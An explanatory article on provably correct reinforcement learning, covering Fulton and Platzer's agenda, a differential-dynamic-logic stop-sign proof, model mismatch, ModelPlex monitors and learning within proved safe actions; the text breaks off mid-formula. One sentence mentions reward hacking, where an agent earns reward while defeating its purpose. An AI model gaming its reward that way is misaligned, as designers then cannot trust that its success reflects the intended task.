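# Provably correct reinforcement learning: learning a safe policy and justifying its safety with accurate, analyzable models

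## Learning a safe policy and proving that it is safe

Provably correct reinforcement learning is a line of research on software that learns by trial and error to control a machine, such as a car, a train or an aircraft. The software should learn to do its job well, while a mathematical proof guarantees that it never brings the machine into a dangerous state. The research combines two older fields, reinforcement learning and formal verification, which is the practice of proving that a program does what its designers require. The name comes from Nathan Fulton and André Platzer, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, a 2018 talk with a paper of the same title, they set the goal and described a first method. Their proofs concern a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, so the safety guarantee depends heavily on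 how accurate the model is.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, acts on an environment step by step. At each step it observes a state (for a car approaching a stop sign, the car's position and speed), picks an action (accelerate, brake) and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy. Researchers usually write the problem down as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less than early ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

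r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on.

The agent does not need to know P or R in advance, which is much of the method's appeal. Fulton and Platzer use a simpler version of the problem, in which a function E gives the single state that follows each action. They assume very little about E, but they do assume that the agent can see the whole state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, treats seeing the whole state as a simplification, because many agents receive only an observation, such as a camera image, and must infer the state from it.

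The agent does not know at first which actions earn rewards, so it has to explore by trying actions and observing the results, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma between gathering new information and collecting the rewards that the agent already knows how to get.

The first kind of harm arises during exploration. A car that has never braked late has no evidence that braking late is a mistake, and it learns from the penalty for running a stop sign only after it has run one. Such mistakes are tolerable in a video game but not on a road, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge that limits the use of such agents in the real world. Training in a simulator avoids real crashes during training,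 but the resulting policy has been trained only on simulated roads, which may differ from real ones.

Harm can also come after training, even if the agent has learned the policy that maximizes its reward. Suppose that braking late saves time worth 0.2 units of reward per trip but causes a crash once in a thousand trips, and that each crash subtracts 100 units. Crashes then subtract an average of 0.1 units per trip, so the best policy brakes late. A penalty of 1,000 units would make braking late the worse choice, but somebody would have to guess the right penalty for every danger in advance. A safety property is a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches, so no amount of reward can justify violating it.

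The agent may also fail to learn what its designers intended. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking, where an agent earns reward while defeating its purpose, and policies that do badly in situations unlike their training. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds a problem specific to agents that act over time, whose actions determine which states they meet next. Small errors can therefore build up, and a policy that withstands small disturbances at each step may still lead to a violation many steps later.

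### Proof relative to a model

Model-based verification starts with a specification, such as that the car's position is always short of the stop sign, and a model of the physical system, such as equations that relate position, speed and acceleration. An engineer writes down both, then proves that the control software meets the specification in that model. The proof covers every sequence of states that the model allows from the permitted starting states. If the model has finitely many states, a computer can sometimes go through all the possibilities, which is called model checking. A moving car has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so the proof needs logical argument, which a theorem prover can check line by line.

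This is a stronger result than a search for failures can give. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for an input that makes the system violate its specification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds none does not guarantee that none exist.

Some tools check a trained policy without a model of the environment, by examining the neural network that computes the policy. Given a range of inputs (say, all the sensor readings that an obstacle straight ahead could produce), they try to prove that no input in the range makes the network choose "forward". Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and consider it the most mature kind for learned policies, although an exact answer can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Step-wise verification covers one decision at a time and leaves out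 how the environment responds. Proving that no whole journey ends in a collision still requires a model of the environment's dynamics, or a cautious approximation of them. Fulton and Platzer also argue that checking the finished policy is too late for a system that has to behave safely while it is still learning.

### The agenda of 2018

Fulton and Platzer compare what verification and reinforcement learning offer. Verification gives strong guarantees, and computers can do much of the analysis, but it has two drawbacks. First, a verified controller is typically nondeterministic, meaning that it specifies which actions are allowed in a state but doesn't choose among them. In their words, it answers "what is safe", not "what is useful". A rule such as "brake at any time, accelerate only if there is room to stop afterwards" may be provably safe, but a car that never moves obeys it. Second, the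 guarantee assumes an accurate model.

Reinforcement learning has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It finds effective policies without a complete model, but it offers no strong safety guarantees. Fulton and Platzer add that people obtain and check the proofs in this field by hand, and that a fully formal version would take decades of proof development. This last objection only partly holds today, because computer-checked proofs have come to require much less effort since 2018. The lack of a guarantee is the more basic problem, since writing proofs faster does not provide a model of the road to prove things about.

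Provably correct reinforcement learning is meant to keep the benefits of both, and the talk gives it three goals: to learn safety, to learn a safe policy, and to justify claims of safety. Fulton and Platzer do not explain the first goal. The closest match elsewhere in the talk is an agent that detects that the world has departed from its model and learns how to return to conditions the model covers. The second goal is more definite. Verification determines which actions are allowed, and the agent learns by trial and error which of them works best, so it stays within the proved limits even while exploring.

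The third goal, justifying the claim that a policy is safe, is easy to overlook because it sounds so similar to learning a safe policy. A policy is safe if it never leads to a dangerous state. This can be true without anyone having good reason to believe it, since a learned controller might be faultless by luck. A justified claim needs evidence that someone other than the designer can inspect. Fulton and Platzer stress that best practice in the car and aircraft industries requires such evidence, and they call the lack of a safety guarantee a "crippling problem" wherever a learned controller could kill someone.

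A proof is evidence of this kind, but a program that has been proved safe can still fail. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a 2018 talk on cyber-physical systems (machines under software control), Platzer gives two possible reasons: the proof was wrong, or the model was not accurate enough. To guard against wrong proofs, he relies on KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that derives its results from a small set of axioms. An inaccurate model is much harder to deal with, because a theorem prover cannot check whether the model matches the physical world.

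### Why not simply test?

The obvious alternative is to let the machine run and count its failures. Fulton and Platzer reject testing alone as intractable for systems such as self-driving cars, and rest this on a calculation from 2016 by two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with the fact that people in the United States drive very far between deaths: there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a probability R of getting through any one mile without a failure, it gets through n miles with probability Rⁿ. To show with confidence C that the car is at least that reliable, it must therefore drive

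n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without one failure. For 95% confidence and the human death rate, n comes to 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the easiest requirement to meet, since it assumes that nobody dies in those miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the fleet would have to drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that the rate is 20% lower than human drivers'. The last calculation allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement.

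| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
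| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The rarer the failure, the longer the wait, so the better the cars get, the harder it becomes to measure how good they are.

Ten years on, part of this argument needs revising, because a company can drive enough miles to get a statistical answer about serious crashes if its fleet is large and its cars are much safer than human drivers. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of 58. Detecting a difference that large takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% improvement. An outside study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than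 people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, although the rate in Austin, where the sample was small, was 4% higher.

Kalra and Paddock's point about timing still holds. They asked whether test drives could demonstrate safety before the public uses the cars, and Waymo collected these miles largely by carrying the public. Waymo bases its decision to release each version of its software on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and uses the crash record only afterwards, as a check. The record also depends on the conditions in which the cars drove. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the vehicles keep to urban roads mapped beforehand and that the worst crashes are still few. The problem is worse for an agent that keeps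 learning, because each change to the policy makes the miles already driven weaker evidence about the current policy.

Kalra and Paddock list mathematical modelling and analysis among the methods that could supplement road tests, and warn that some uncertainty will remain whatever the method. Road tests give an estimate of how often something goes wrong on real roads, while a proof shows that a particular failure never happens in a model of the road.

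### Accurate, analyzable and perfect models

"Accurate" has a weaker sense here than in everyday use. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second has to stop before a sign. If the brakes slow it by b metres per second every second, it stops after 20²/(2b) metres.

A perfect model would predict the exact stopping point each time, but it would have to include the tyres, the load, the temperature of the brakes and the film of water on the road. Nobody has such a model or could prove much about it. A simpler model assumes only that b lies between 5 and 9, so it predicts that the car will stop after 22 to 40 metres. This model is accurate as long as the actual distance, such as 33 metres, always falls within that range. It is also analyzable, meaning simple enough for someone to prove a safety property of it. One line of algebra shows that a car which brakes at least 40 metres before the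 sign never passes it.

A model that fixes b at exactly 8 is just as easy to analyze, and it yields a proof that 25 metres is enough. On a wet road where b is really 6, a driver who trusts the proof and starts braking 26 metres before the line crosses it at about 9 metres per second. The proof contains no error, but the theorem no longer applies because the car has done something the model rules out, which is called a model mismatch.

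Fulton and Platzer define accuracy in much the same way. After action a in state s, the model allows a set of states M(s, a), and the world actually moves to a state E(s, a). The model is accurate if E(s, a) belongs to M(s, a) for every state s under consideration and every action a that the controller allows there. The definition puts no condition on forbidden actions, so an accurate model may be quite wrong about what happens when a car takes a bend too fast, provided the controller never allows it.

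The range of b has to be wide enough to cover what actually happens, but widening it weakens the safety guarantees that can be proved. Letting b fall to 2, to allow for ice, raises the provably safe braking distance from 40 metres to 100, which is far more room than a car should leave on a dry road. With no lower limit on b, the model could hardly be wrong, but no braking distance would be provably safe.

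Fulton and Platzer claim that accurate, analyzable models often exist. They also raise the objection that perfect models do not exist and that the models engineers have are accurate only some of the time.

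## A car and a stop sign: a proved model and the limits of the proof

A car that has to stop before a sign is a standard teaching example in the verification of moving machines, and its proof is short enough to follow in full. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) use it in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* to explain how such proofs work before discussing the assumptions behind them. The car is at position x on a straight road, with speed v and acceleration a, and the sign is at position m. The car can brake at a rate b or speed up at a rate A, and it chooses between them at least once every ε seconds.

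### The model line by line

The model is a hybrid program, which combines the separate choices of a controller with continuous motion. Together with the safety claim it takes five lines:

```
1   v² ≤ 2b(m−x)  ∧  v ≥ 0  ∧  A ≥ 0  ∧  b > 0   →
2   [{ { a := −b   ∪   ?(2b(m−x) ≥ v² + (A+b)(Aε² + 2εv)); a := A };
3      t := 0;
4      { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
5   }*]  x ≤ m
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". Line 1 requires that, at the start, the car is standing still or moving forwards, its brakes work (b is above zero), and it is slow enough, or far enough from the sign, to stop in time.

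Line 2 is the controller. The symbol := gives a variable a new value, and ∪ means that either of two alternatives may run. The car may set its acceleration to −b, which is full braking, or to A. The question mark introduces a test, or guard, and only runs that pass it continue. So the car may brake at any time, but it may accelerate only when the guard holds.

Line 3 sets a clock t to zero, and line 4 moves the car. A prime means a rate of change, so the position changes at rate v, the speed at rate a and the clock at rate 1. The conditions after the & sign keep the speed from dropping below zero, because braking does not send a car backwards, and keep the clock from passing ε, so the controller can always act again within that time. The motion may also end sooner, so the proof covers controllers that react faster or at irregular intervals.

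The star in line 5 repeats lines 2 to 4 any number of times. The square brackets come from differential dynamic logic (dL), which researchers use to state and prove properties of hybrid programs. For a program α and a condition φ, the formula [α]φ means that φ is true in every state that α can reach. Together, the five lines mean that a car that starts under the conditions in line 1 never passes the sign, whichever of the program's choices it follows and however long it drives.

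Because b, A and ε are symbols, not fixed numbers, one proof covers strong and weak brakes, and fast and slow computers. The model's layout, a loop of a control step followed by continuous motion, is common. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) also uses it, for a vehicle that follows a series of waypoints.

### Deriving the guard

A car that brakes at rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. It can stop before the sign as long as this distance is no more than m − x. Multiplying both sides by 2b gives the stopping condition:

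v² ≤ 2b(m − x)

A controller that monitored the road continuously could accelerate until the car's stopping distance equaled its distance to the stop sign, and then brake. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) begin their stop-sign tutorial, *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, with such a car, but they point out that it would be difficult or even impossible to build. Real sensors take measurements only at intervals, so before accelerating, the controller has to check that the car could still stop if the next choice came a full ε seconds later.

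After ε seconds of acceleration the speed is v + Aε, and the car has travelled vε + Aε²/2 metres. Putting both into the stopping condition gives

(v + Aε)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vε − Aε²/2)

and multiplying out and collecting terms gives

v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv) ≤ 2b(m − x)

which is the guard in line 2.

Suppose b is 5 m/s², A is 2 m/s², ε is half a second, and the car is travelling at 10 m/s. The left side is 100 + 7 × 10.5 = 173.5, and the right side is ten times the distance to the sign in metres, so the car may accelerate only if it is at least 17.35 metres away. In the next half second it would travel 5.25 metres and reach 11 m/s, from which it needs 12.1 metres to stop. These distances add up to exactly 17.35 metres, so the guard requires no more distance than the car needs.

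The safety margin has to grow with the car's speed, although a fixed one would be simpler. During the half second of acceleration, the car travels 5.25 metres if it starts at 10 metres per second and 15.25 metres if it starts at 30. Quesel and colleagues note that no constant margin is large enough for every case the proof has to cover.

### Why the proof covers every journey

The loop can run any number of times, so the proof relies on an invariant rather than checking each possible journey. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every pass through the loop and implies the safety property. The stopping condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) meets all three requirements. The safety property x ≤ m is not itself an invariant, because a car one metre before the sign at 10 metres per second satisfies it but will violate it a moment later.

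It holds at the start because line 1 assumes it. It also implies safety. Since v² is never negative, 2b(m − x) cannot be negative, and because b is positive, x is at most m.

It remains to show that the condition still holds whichever choice the car makes. While the car brakes, v² falls at a rate of 2bv. The other side, 2b(m − x), falls at the same rate because the car is approaching the sign at speed v. The gap between the two sides stays constant, so a car that could stop in time when it began to brake still can. While the car accelerates, v² rises and the gap shrinks, but the guard ensures that the condition will hold after ε seconds. It also holds at every earlier moment, since the distance the car needs only grows as it keeps accelerating.

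KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL, can check this argument mechanically. Quesel and colleagues describe the main steps for its predecessor, KeYmaera. The prover breaks down the formula by following the program's structure. A choice requires a proof for both alternatives, an assignment becomes a substitution, and a loop requires an invariant, which the user can supply. Where the equations of motion have simple solutions, the prover uses them; otherwise it can reason from rates of change, much as the braking argument above does. The result is a statement about real numbers, which a standard algorithm, quantifier elimination, can decide. In the worst case, its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so small models are far easier to prove.

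Failed proof attempts can be useful too. When Quesel and colleagues removed the guard from a stop-sign model, the prover produced a counterexample in which a car 23 metres before the sign, travelling at 986 metres per second (if the units are metres and seconds), passes it within a tenth of a second. The model does not rule out this absurd speed. The unfinished proof also contained the condition b ≥ v²/(2(m − x)), which is the missing stopping condition in another form. *KeYmaera X* (Fulton, 2017), a tutorial on the newer prover, advises readers to expect such failures, because most early attempts fail because they lack an obvious assumption, such as that some quantity is positive.

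Until recently, proofs about harder systems took a lot of expert work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5 propose proofs for KeYmaera X to check. After each failure, GPT-5 summarized what had gone wrong and tried again. The combination proved all five test problems within a budget of $24 each, while KeYmaera X's existing automation proved none. One problem involved a train with air brakes, and another, involving the cooling system of a nuclear plant, had taken a human expert three days.

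For four of the five problems, the system could also work out which control choices are safe, the same task as deriving the guard above. However, the equations of motion were part of its input, and neither the language model nor the prover compared them with a real train.

### A valid proof on a wet road

Suppose the road is wet and full braking slows the car by only 4 metres per second every second, but the controller still uses b = 5. At 17.35 metres from the sign and 10 metres per second, the guard holds and the car accelerates. Half a second later, it is 12.1 metres from the sign and moving at 11 metres per second. It then brakes fully but needs 15.1 metres to stop, so it passes the sign at nearly 5 metres per second and stops about 3 metres beyond it.

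This is a model mismatch. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to this car. The following table gives the outcome for several true braking rates. In every case, the controller assumes a braking rate of 5 and the car accelerates at 17.35 metres.

| True braking rate | Distance needed, including the half second of acceleration | Where the car stops | Speed at the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
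| 6 | 15.3 m | 2.0 m before the sign | – |
| 5 | 17.35 m | at the sign | 0 |
| 4 | 20.4 m | 3.0 m past it | 4.9 m/s |
| 3 | 25.4 m | 8.1 m past it | 7.0 m/s |
| 2 | 35.5 m | 18.2 m past it | 8.5 m/s |

The car is still safe if its brakes are stronger than the model assumes. With weaker brakes, the overshoot grows faster and faster as the true braking rate falls. Even on the wet road, the car could have avoided the accident by braking at 17.35 metres, since it would have stopped after another 12.5. It ran past the sign because its guard used the wrong braking rate and allowed it to accelerate first. Fulton and colleagues point out that a guard is derived from the solution of the equations of motion, so if the equations do not describe the car, the guard is wrong too. Comparing predicted and observed motion at run time, as in the cruise-control case, could reveal the weak brakes, but only after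 the car had used them, which would be too late if it first did so on the approach to this sign.

A wrong model can also make the proof too easy. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must not exceed a set speed. Their first version of the model only allows motion at or below the set speed. The safety claim can then be proved even for a faulty controller that always accelerates, because the model keeps the speed within the limit whatever the controller does. They fix the model by letting the motion continue above the set speed, so the claim remains true for the good controller but becomes false for the faulty one.

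The stop-sign model of 2020 has a small, harmless gap of this sort. With the numbers used here, a car that has stopped within 35 centimetres of the sign is not allowed to accelerate, and braking would make its speed negative, which line 4 excludes. So no time can pass in the model from then on, although a real car can wait at a line. Quesel and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a third choice that lets a stopped car stay put.

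Software can also depart from the model. In the hybrid program, position and speed are exact real numbers, but a real controller may use rounded integers, which can overflow. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2025) combines a proof about a stop-sign controller written in Java with a dL proof about the car's motion, whose invariant is the same stopping condition. The controller receives the car's distance from the sign and its speed, both rounded to the nearest hundredth. To allow for the rounding, its braking test treats the car as slightly faster and closer to the sign than measured. The combined proof shows that the car never passes the sign. It accounts for the differences between the model and the software, but still assumes that the braking rate is correct.

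### Why accurate models often exist

Fulton and Platzer illustrate their claim about accurate, analyzable models with a stop-sign program but do not argue for the claim at length. Quesel and colleagues give most of an argument for it in their tutorial.

The basic equations are few and well known. For every car, position changes at the rate of the speed, and speed at the rate of the acceleration. Quesel and colleagues consider these equations enough to model basic interactions between cars. The numbers vary from car to car and from day to day, but the theorem does not fix them.

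Nondeterminism can cover what the modeller does not know, as a range of braking rates did earlier. A realistic equation for braking includes brake torque, the car's mass, two kinds of friction and air drag. Quesel and colleagues replace it with the assumption that the braking rate lies between a minimum b and a maximum B, which adds one variable to their model instead of five. They treat the controller in the same way. Once the guard holds, it may pick any acceleration between −B and A, so one proof covers many controllers, including ones not yet written.

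Finally, a safety proof needs only the worst case, which for the stop sign is the weakest braking. At 10 metres per second, a controller that assumes b = 4 may accelerate only if the sign is at least 20.4 metres away, instead of 17.35. With those three extra metres, the proof covers both the dry road and the wet one. Quesel and colleagues handle disturbances from the road surface in a similar way, by replacing an equation with an inequality. If the road can reduce the effect of the brakes by at most a fifth, a car that brakes at 5 slows down at a rate of at least 4, and the proof needs only that bound. The engineer still has to find the bound, but that is easier than predicting the exact rate for every stretch of road.

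Proofs of this kind exist for much more than a teaching example. Fulton and colleagues cite five kinds of system:

- adaptive cruise control, where Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, model cars that coordinate their actions on a street;
- the European Train Control System;
- protocols that keep aircraft from colliding, which a later case takes up;
- quadcopters;
- ground robots that move among obstacles.

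The train proof shows how much such a model can contain. Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, proved that trains under their controller do not collide, even when disturbances affect the motion. They also proved liveness, the property that a system eventually does something useful, which rules out the trivial solution of trains that never move. They designed the controller themselves from the system's informal specification, so the result applies to that design and not to the software on any particular train.

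These examples support the word "often" for machines whose danger depends mainly on positions and speeds. Fulton and colleagues say that a model of a car or a quadcopter typically has 10 to 15 differential equations. None of the examples is a machine that has to interpret a busy street by itself.

### Three assumptions behind the proofs

Fulton and colleagues name three assumptions on which such proofs typically rest, and they write that all three break down in real autonomous systems.

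The proof assumes that the machine knows the state of the world. The stop-sign controller uses m, the position of the sign, but the car has to estimate m from a camera image. If the estimate may be off by up to a metre, the controller can act as if the sign were a metre closer. Proofs about ground robots typically assume that the robot knows where all relevant obstacles are, within some such bound. But if the camera misses the sign altogether, there is no bound to use, and the guard permits the car to accelerate towards the stop line.

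The proof also assumes that the designer knows what every agent might do, including the other drivers. The model need not specify which action they will take, but it must include every action they could take. Physics limits what a car can do in half a second, but drivers can still break traffic rules. If the model lets an oncoming driver swerve into the lane at any moment, hardly any speed is provably safe.

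Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for automated driving that does not require a model of how drivers decide. As *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains, RSS treats each vehicle as a black box and imposes a contract on it. In the simplest case, the contract requires a minimum distance to the car in front and prescribes a response if the gap gets too small. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X to prove that the rules for driving behind another car prevent collisions. The guarantee depends on everybody keeping to the contract, and *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) lists this among its assumptions: "All vehicles do comply with RSS rules." That may be reasonable for automated cars, whose makers can build the rules in, but it is a bold assumption for human drivers.

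The last assumption is that the equations of motion are accurate enough to predict how each action affects the quantities that matter for safety. The wet road violates it. Ranges and worst-case bounds address this assumption better than the other two, because an engineer can measure how well brakes work on ice.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, raise the more basic objection that, for a car in rush-hour city traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model would need. They add that loose models, which allow for more than can really happen, are likely to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice. This counts against using nondeterminism to cover the unknown. Covering a wet road takes only a few metres of extra distance, but if the model has to cover everything a pedestrian might do, the car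 may never be allowed to move.

The researchers propose making the assumptions explicit and checking them while the machine runs. The designer looks for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety and that the machine can monitor efficiently. By 2017 the researchers had shown this was feasible in simple cases.

Fulton and colleagues reply to such doubts that pessimism about proof is "premature". They argue partly that relying on statistics alone is worse, because it takes many test miles and the count must start again after even a slight modification to the machine. They cite the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and the death caused by an Uber test car in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is as safe as the original.

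Proof does have an advantage when a machine changes. New brakes change the value of b, and the stop-sign theorem already covers every positive value. But a change to how an aircraft flies would require new equations and a new proof. In both cases, someone has to notice that the old model no longer fits.

Fulton and colleagues concede that current verification techniques are not sufficient for designing safe autonomous machines. They propose that a machine should keep checking the assumptions behind its guards and, when one fails, work out why, build a corrected model and derive new control rules with a new proof. Their own experiments with this approach were exploratory. The car at the stop sign would learn from earlier braking that b has dropped to 4. From then on, when travelling at 10 metres per second, it would accelerate only if the sign was at least 20.4 metres away.

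## Adaptive cruise control: learning inside a proved set of safe actions

The proved stop-sign controller does not specify whether the car should brake or accelerate when both are safe. Justified Speculative Control (JSC), which Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018, leaves that choice to a reinforcement learning agent. While the world behaves as the model allows, the agent may pick only actions that the proved controller allows. When the world departs from the model, the agent may pick any action. Fulton and Platzer tried the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to follow the car ahead.

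### Turning a proof into run-time checks

To apply this rule, the car's software must check at every control step whether the proved controller allows the proposed action and whether the model allows the car's latest movement. ModelPlex, a procedure in KeYmaera X, derives both checks from the proved model. Mitsch and Platzer explain in *ModelPlex* (2016) why simpler checks fail. Checking the safety property detects a violation only after it has happened. For example, a water tank that has passed its maximum level has already overflowed. Checking the invariant is also too late, because once the invariant fails, the proof no longer covers the controller.

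ModelPlex therefore checks changes of state. Let x stand for the values of the variables before one pass through the control loop, and x⁺ for their values afterwards. If ctrl is the controller and plant is the motion, the condition to check is

⟨ctrl; plant⟩ (x = x⁺)

Angle brackets mean that at least one run of the program ends in a state where the condition holds, whereas square brackets require this of every run. So the formula is true exactly when some run of the model goes from the old values to the new ones.

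This formula contains choices and differential equations, so a car's computer could not easily evaluate it while the car is moving. KeYmaera X therefore reduces it to arithmetic beforehand, using the same kind of steps as in the stop-sign proof. The arithmetic has an "or" for each choice, and KeYmaera X proves that it implies the original formula. On the road, the computer only has to put the measured numbers into the arithmetic.

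Fulton and Platzer illustrate the result with a car on a straight line:

```
{ {a := A  ∪  a := 0};  {p′ = v, v′ = a} }*
```

The car, at position p with speed v, either accelerates at rate A or coasts. It has no brakes, and the safety property is only that it never rolls backwards. The check on its actions is the controller monitor:

(a⁺ = A ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p) ∨ (a⁺ = 0 ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p)

The symbol ∨ means "or". The controller may set the acceleration to A or to 0, but may not alter the speed or position directly. A proposal to accelerate at 2A fails the check.

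The model monitor also checks the motion over the elapsed time t:

(t ≥ 0 ∧ a⁺ = A ∧ v⁺ = v + At ∧ p⁺ = p + vt + At²/2) ∨ (t ≥ 0 ∧ a⁺ = 0 ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p + vt)

If A is 2 m/s² and the car starts at 10 m/s, half a second of acceleration must bring it to 11 m/s and move it 5.25 metres. Suppose the car chose to accelerate but reached only 10.4 m/s and travelled only 5.1 metres in that time, perhaps because it was climbing a hill. Neither half of the formula is then true, so the monitor reports a model mismatch.

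Taken literally, these equations would also fail if a sensor were wrong by a millimetre. Mitsch and Platzer therefore note that a monitor needs some slack for the physics that a model leaves out. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer provide such slack by adding to the acceleration a disturbance that can take any value between two bounds. The model then allows a range of motions, and its guard assumes the worst disturbance within those bounds.

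It is easy to make mistakes when writing such monitors by hand. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a model that sets its clock to zero before the motion starts. A programmer might copy this into the monitor as a check that the clock is zero, but the clock will have advanced by the time the monitor runs. A programmer might also check a limit, such as that a water level cannot be negative, only at the end of a step, even though it must also hold at the beginning.

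### The learning loop

With both monitors in place, JSC adds little to an ordinary learning algorithm. At each step the software does the following:

1. It uses the model monitor to check whether the last action and the model together explain the change from the previous state to the current one.
2. If they do, it removes every action that fails the controller monitor in the current state, and the learning algorithm chooses among the rest.
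3. If they do not, the learning algorithm chooses among all actions.
4. The agent carries out the action and observes the new state and the reward, and the learning algorithm updates what it has learned.

In symbols, the agent may take action uᵢ in state sᵢ if

CM(uᵢ, sᵢ) ∨ ¬MM(sᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

where CM is the controller monitor, MM is the model monitor and ¬ means "not". At the start there is no earlier change to check, so MM counts as true. The pseudocode in the paper contains a slip, because it gives the model monitor the initial "do nothing" action at every step. The formal definition uses the last action taken, and the safety theorem rests on that definition.

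"Speculative" refers to the unproved actions of step 3. Fulton and Platzer call them justified because they were forbidden on the basis of the model, which has just turned out to be wrong. Their slides show an agent near an obstacle, where the model predicts a safe path but the real path ends in a crash. Confining the agent to the model's "safe" actions would make little sense there.

### Why the learned policy inherits the proof

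The safety theorem, Theorem 1 in the paper, starts from a proved formula of the same form as the stop-sign theorem:

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

If the software takes its monitors from this formula and the model is accurate, every state that the agent reaches while learning is safe. Accuracy has the same meaning as before: after any action that the controller allows, the model's predictions include what really happens. The paper's Definition 3 states this in terms of hybrid programs. Write u(s) for the state just after the agent has set its controls, E(s, u) for the state to which the world then moves, and ⟦α⟧ for the set of all pairs of states that a run of program α can connect. The model is accurate if, for every state s and action u under consideration,

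(s, u(s)) ∈ ⟦ctrl⟧ implies (u(s), E(s, u)) ∈ ⟦plant⟧

Fulton and Platzer leave the full proof to a technical report, CMU-CS-17-127. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives the proof of a similar theorem for several models at once. The proof becomes a short induction when there is only one model.

The agent starts in a state that satisfies init, which is safe because the loop in the proved formula may run zero times. Suppose that every change so far has fitted the model. The model monitor is then true, so the agent has to pick an action that passes the controller monitor, which makes the action a possible run of ctrl. Because the model is accurate, the motion that follows is a possible run of plant. The agent's history is therefore one run of {ctrl; plant}*. The proof covers all such runs, so the new state is also safe.

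This argument does not depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so the theorem holds for untrained and fully trained agents, whether they store their experience in a table or in a neural network. Fulton and Platzer extend it to a policy taken out of the learning process, if the policy has a known safe fallback. Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, nevertheless advises engineers to keep the monitors running after deployment, because learning algorithms are hard to implement in a provably correct way.

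One step of the induction assumes that the model monitor is true whenever a change fits the model, but ModelPlex guarantees only the reverse, that a change fits the model whenever the monitor is true. Fulton and Platzer note that some monitors are conservative and give false alarms. In Mitsch and Platzer's original design, a false alarm does little harm because the machine falls back on an action proved safe. In JSC, a false alarm lets the agent take any action, even though the model is accurate. The theorem therefore requires a model monitor without false alarms. The straight-line car has one, since its monitor is equivalent to its model, but a noisy sensor could still set it off.

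Engineers can also use a controller monitor before the car drives. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use the monitor as a specification for a trained neural network. They prove that the network's output passes the monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant, so the car does not need to check each action on the road. The proof still depends on the model of the motion, and it applies only to a network that has stopped learning.

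### Two cars as one moving stop sign

The cruise-control model describes two cars by the gap between them. Here r is the gap, v is the rate at which it changes (negative when the follower is catching up) and a is the relative acceleration. With the paper's variable names shortened, the model is:

```
r ≥ 0  ∧  A > 0  ∧  B > 0  ∧  T > 0  ∧  r ≥ v²/(2A)   →
[{ { a := A
     ∪  ?(r + vT − BT²/2 ≥ (v − BT)²/(2A));  a := −B
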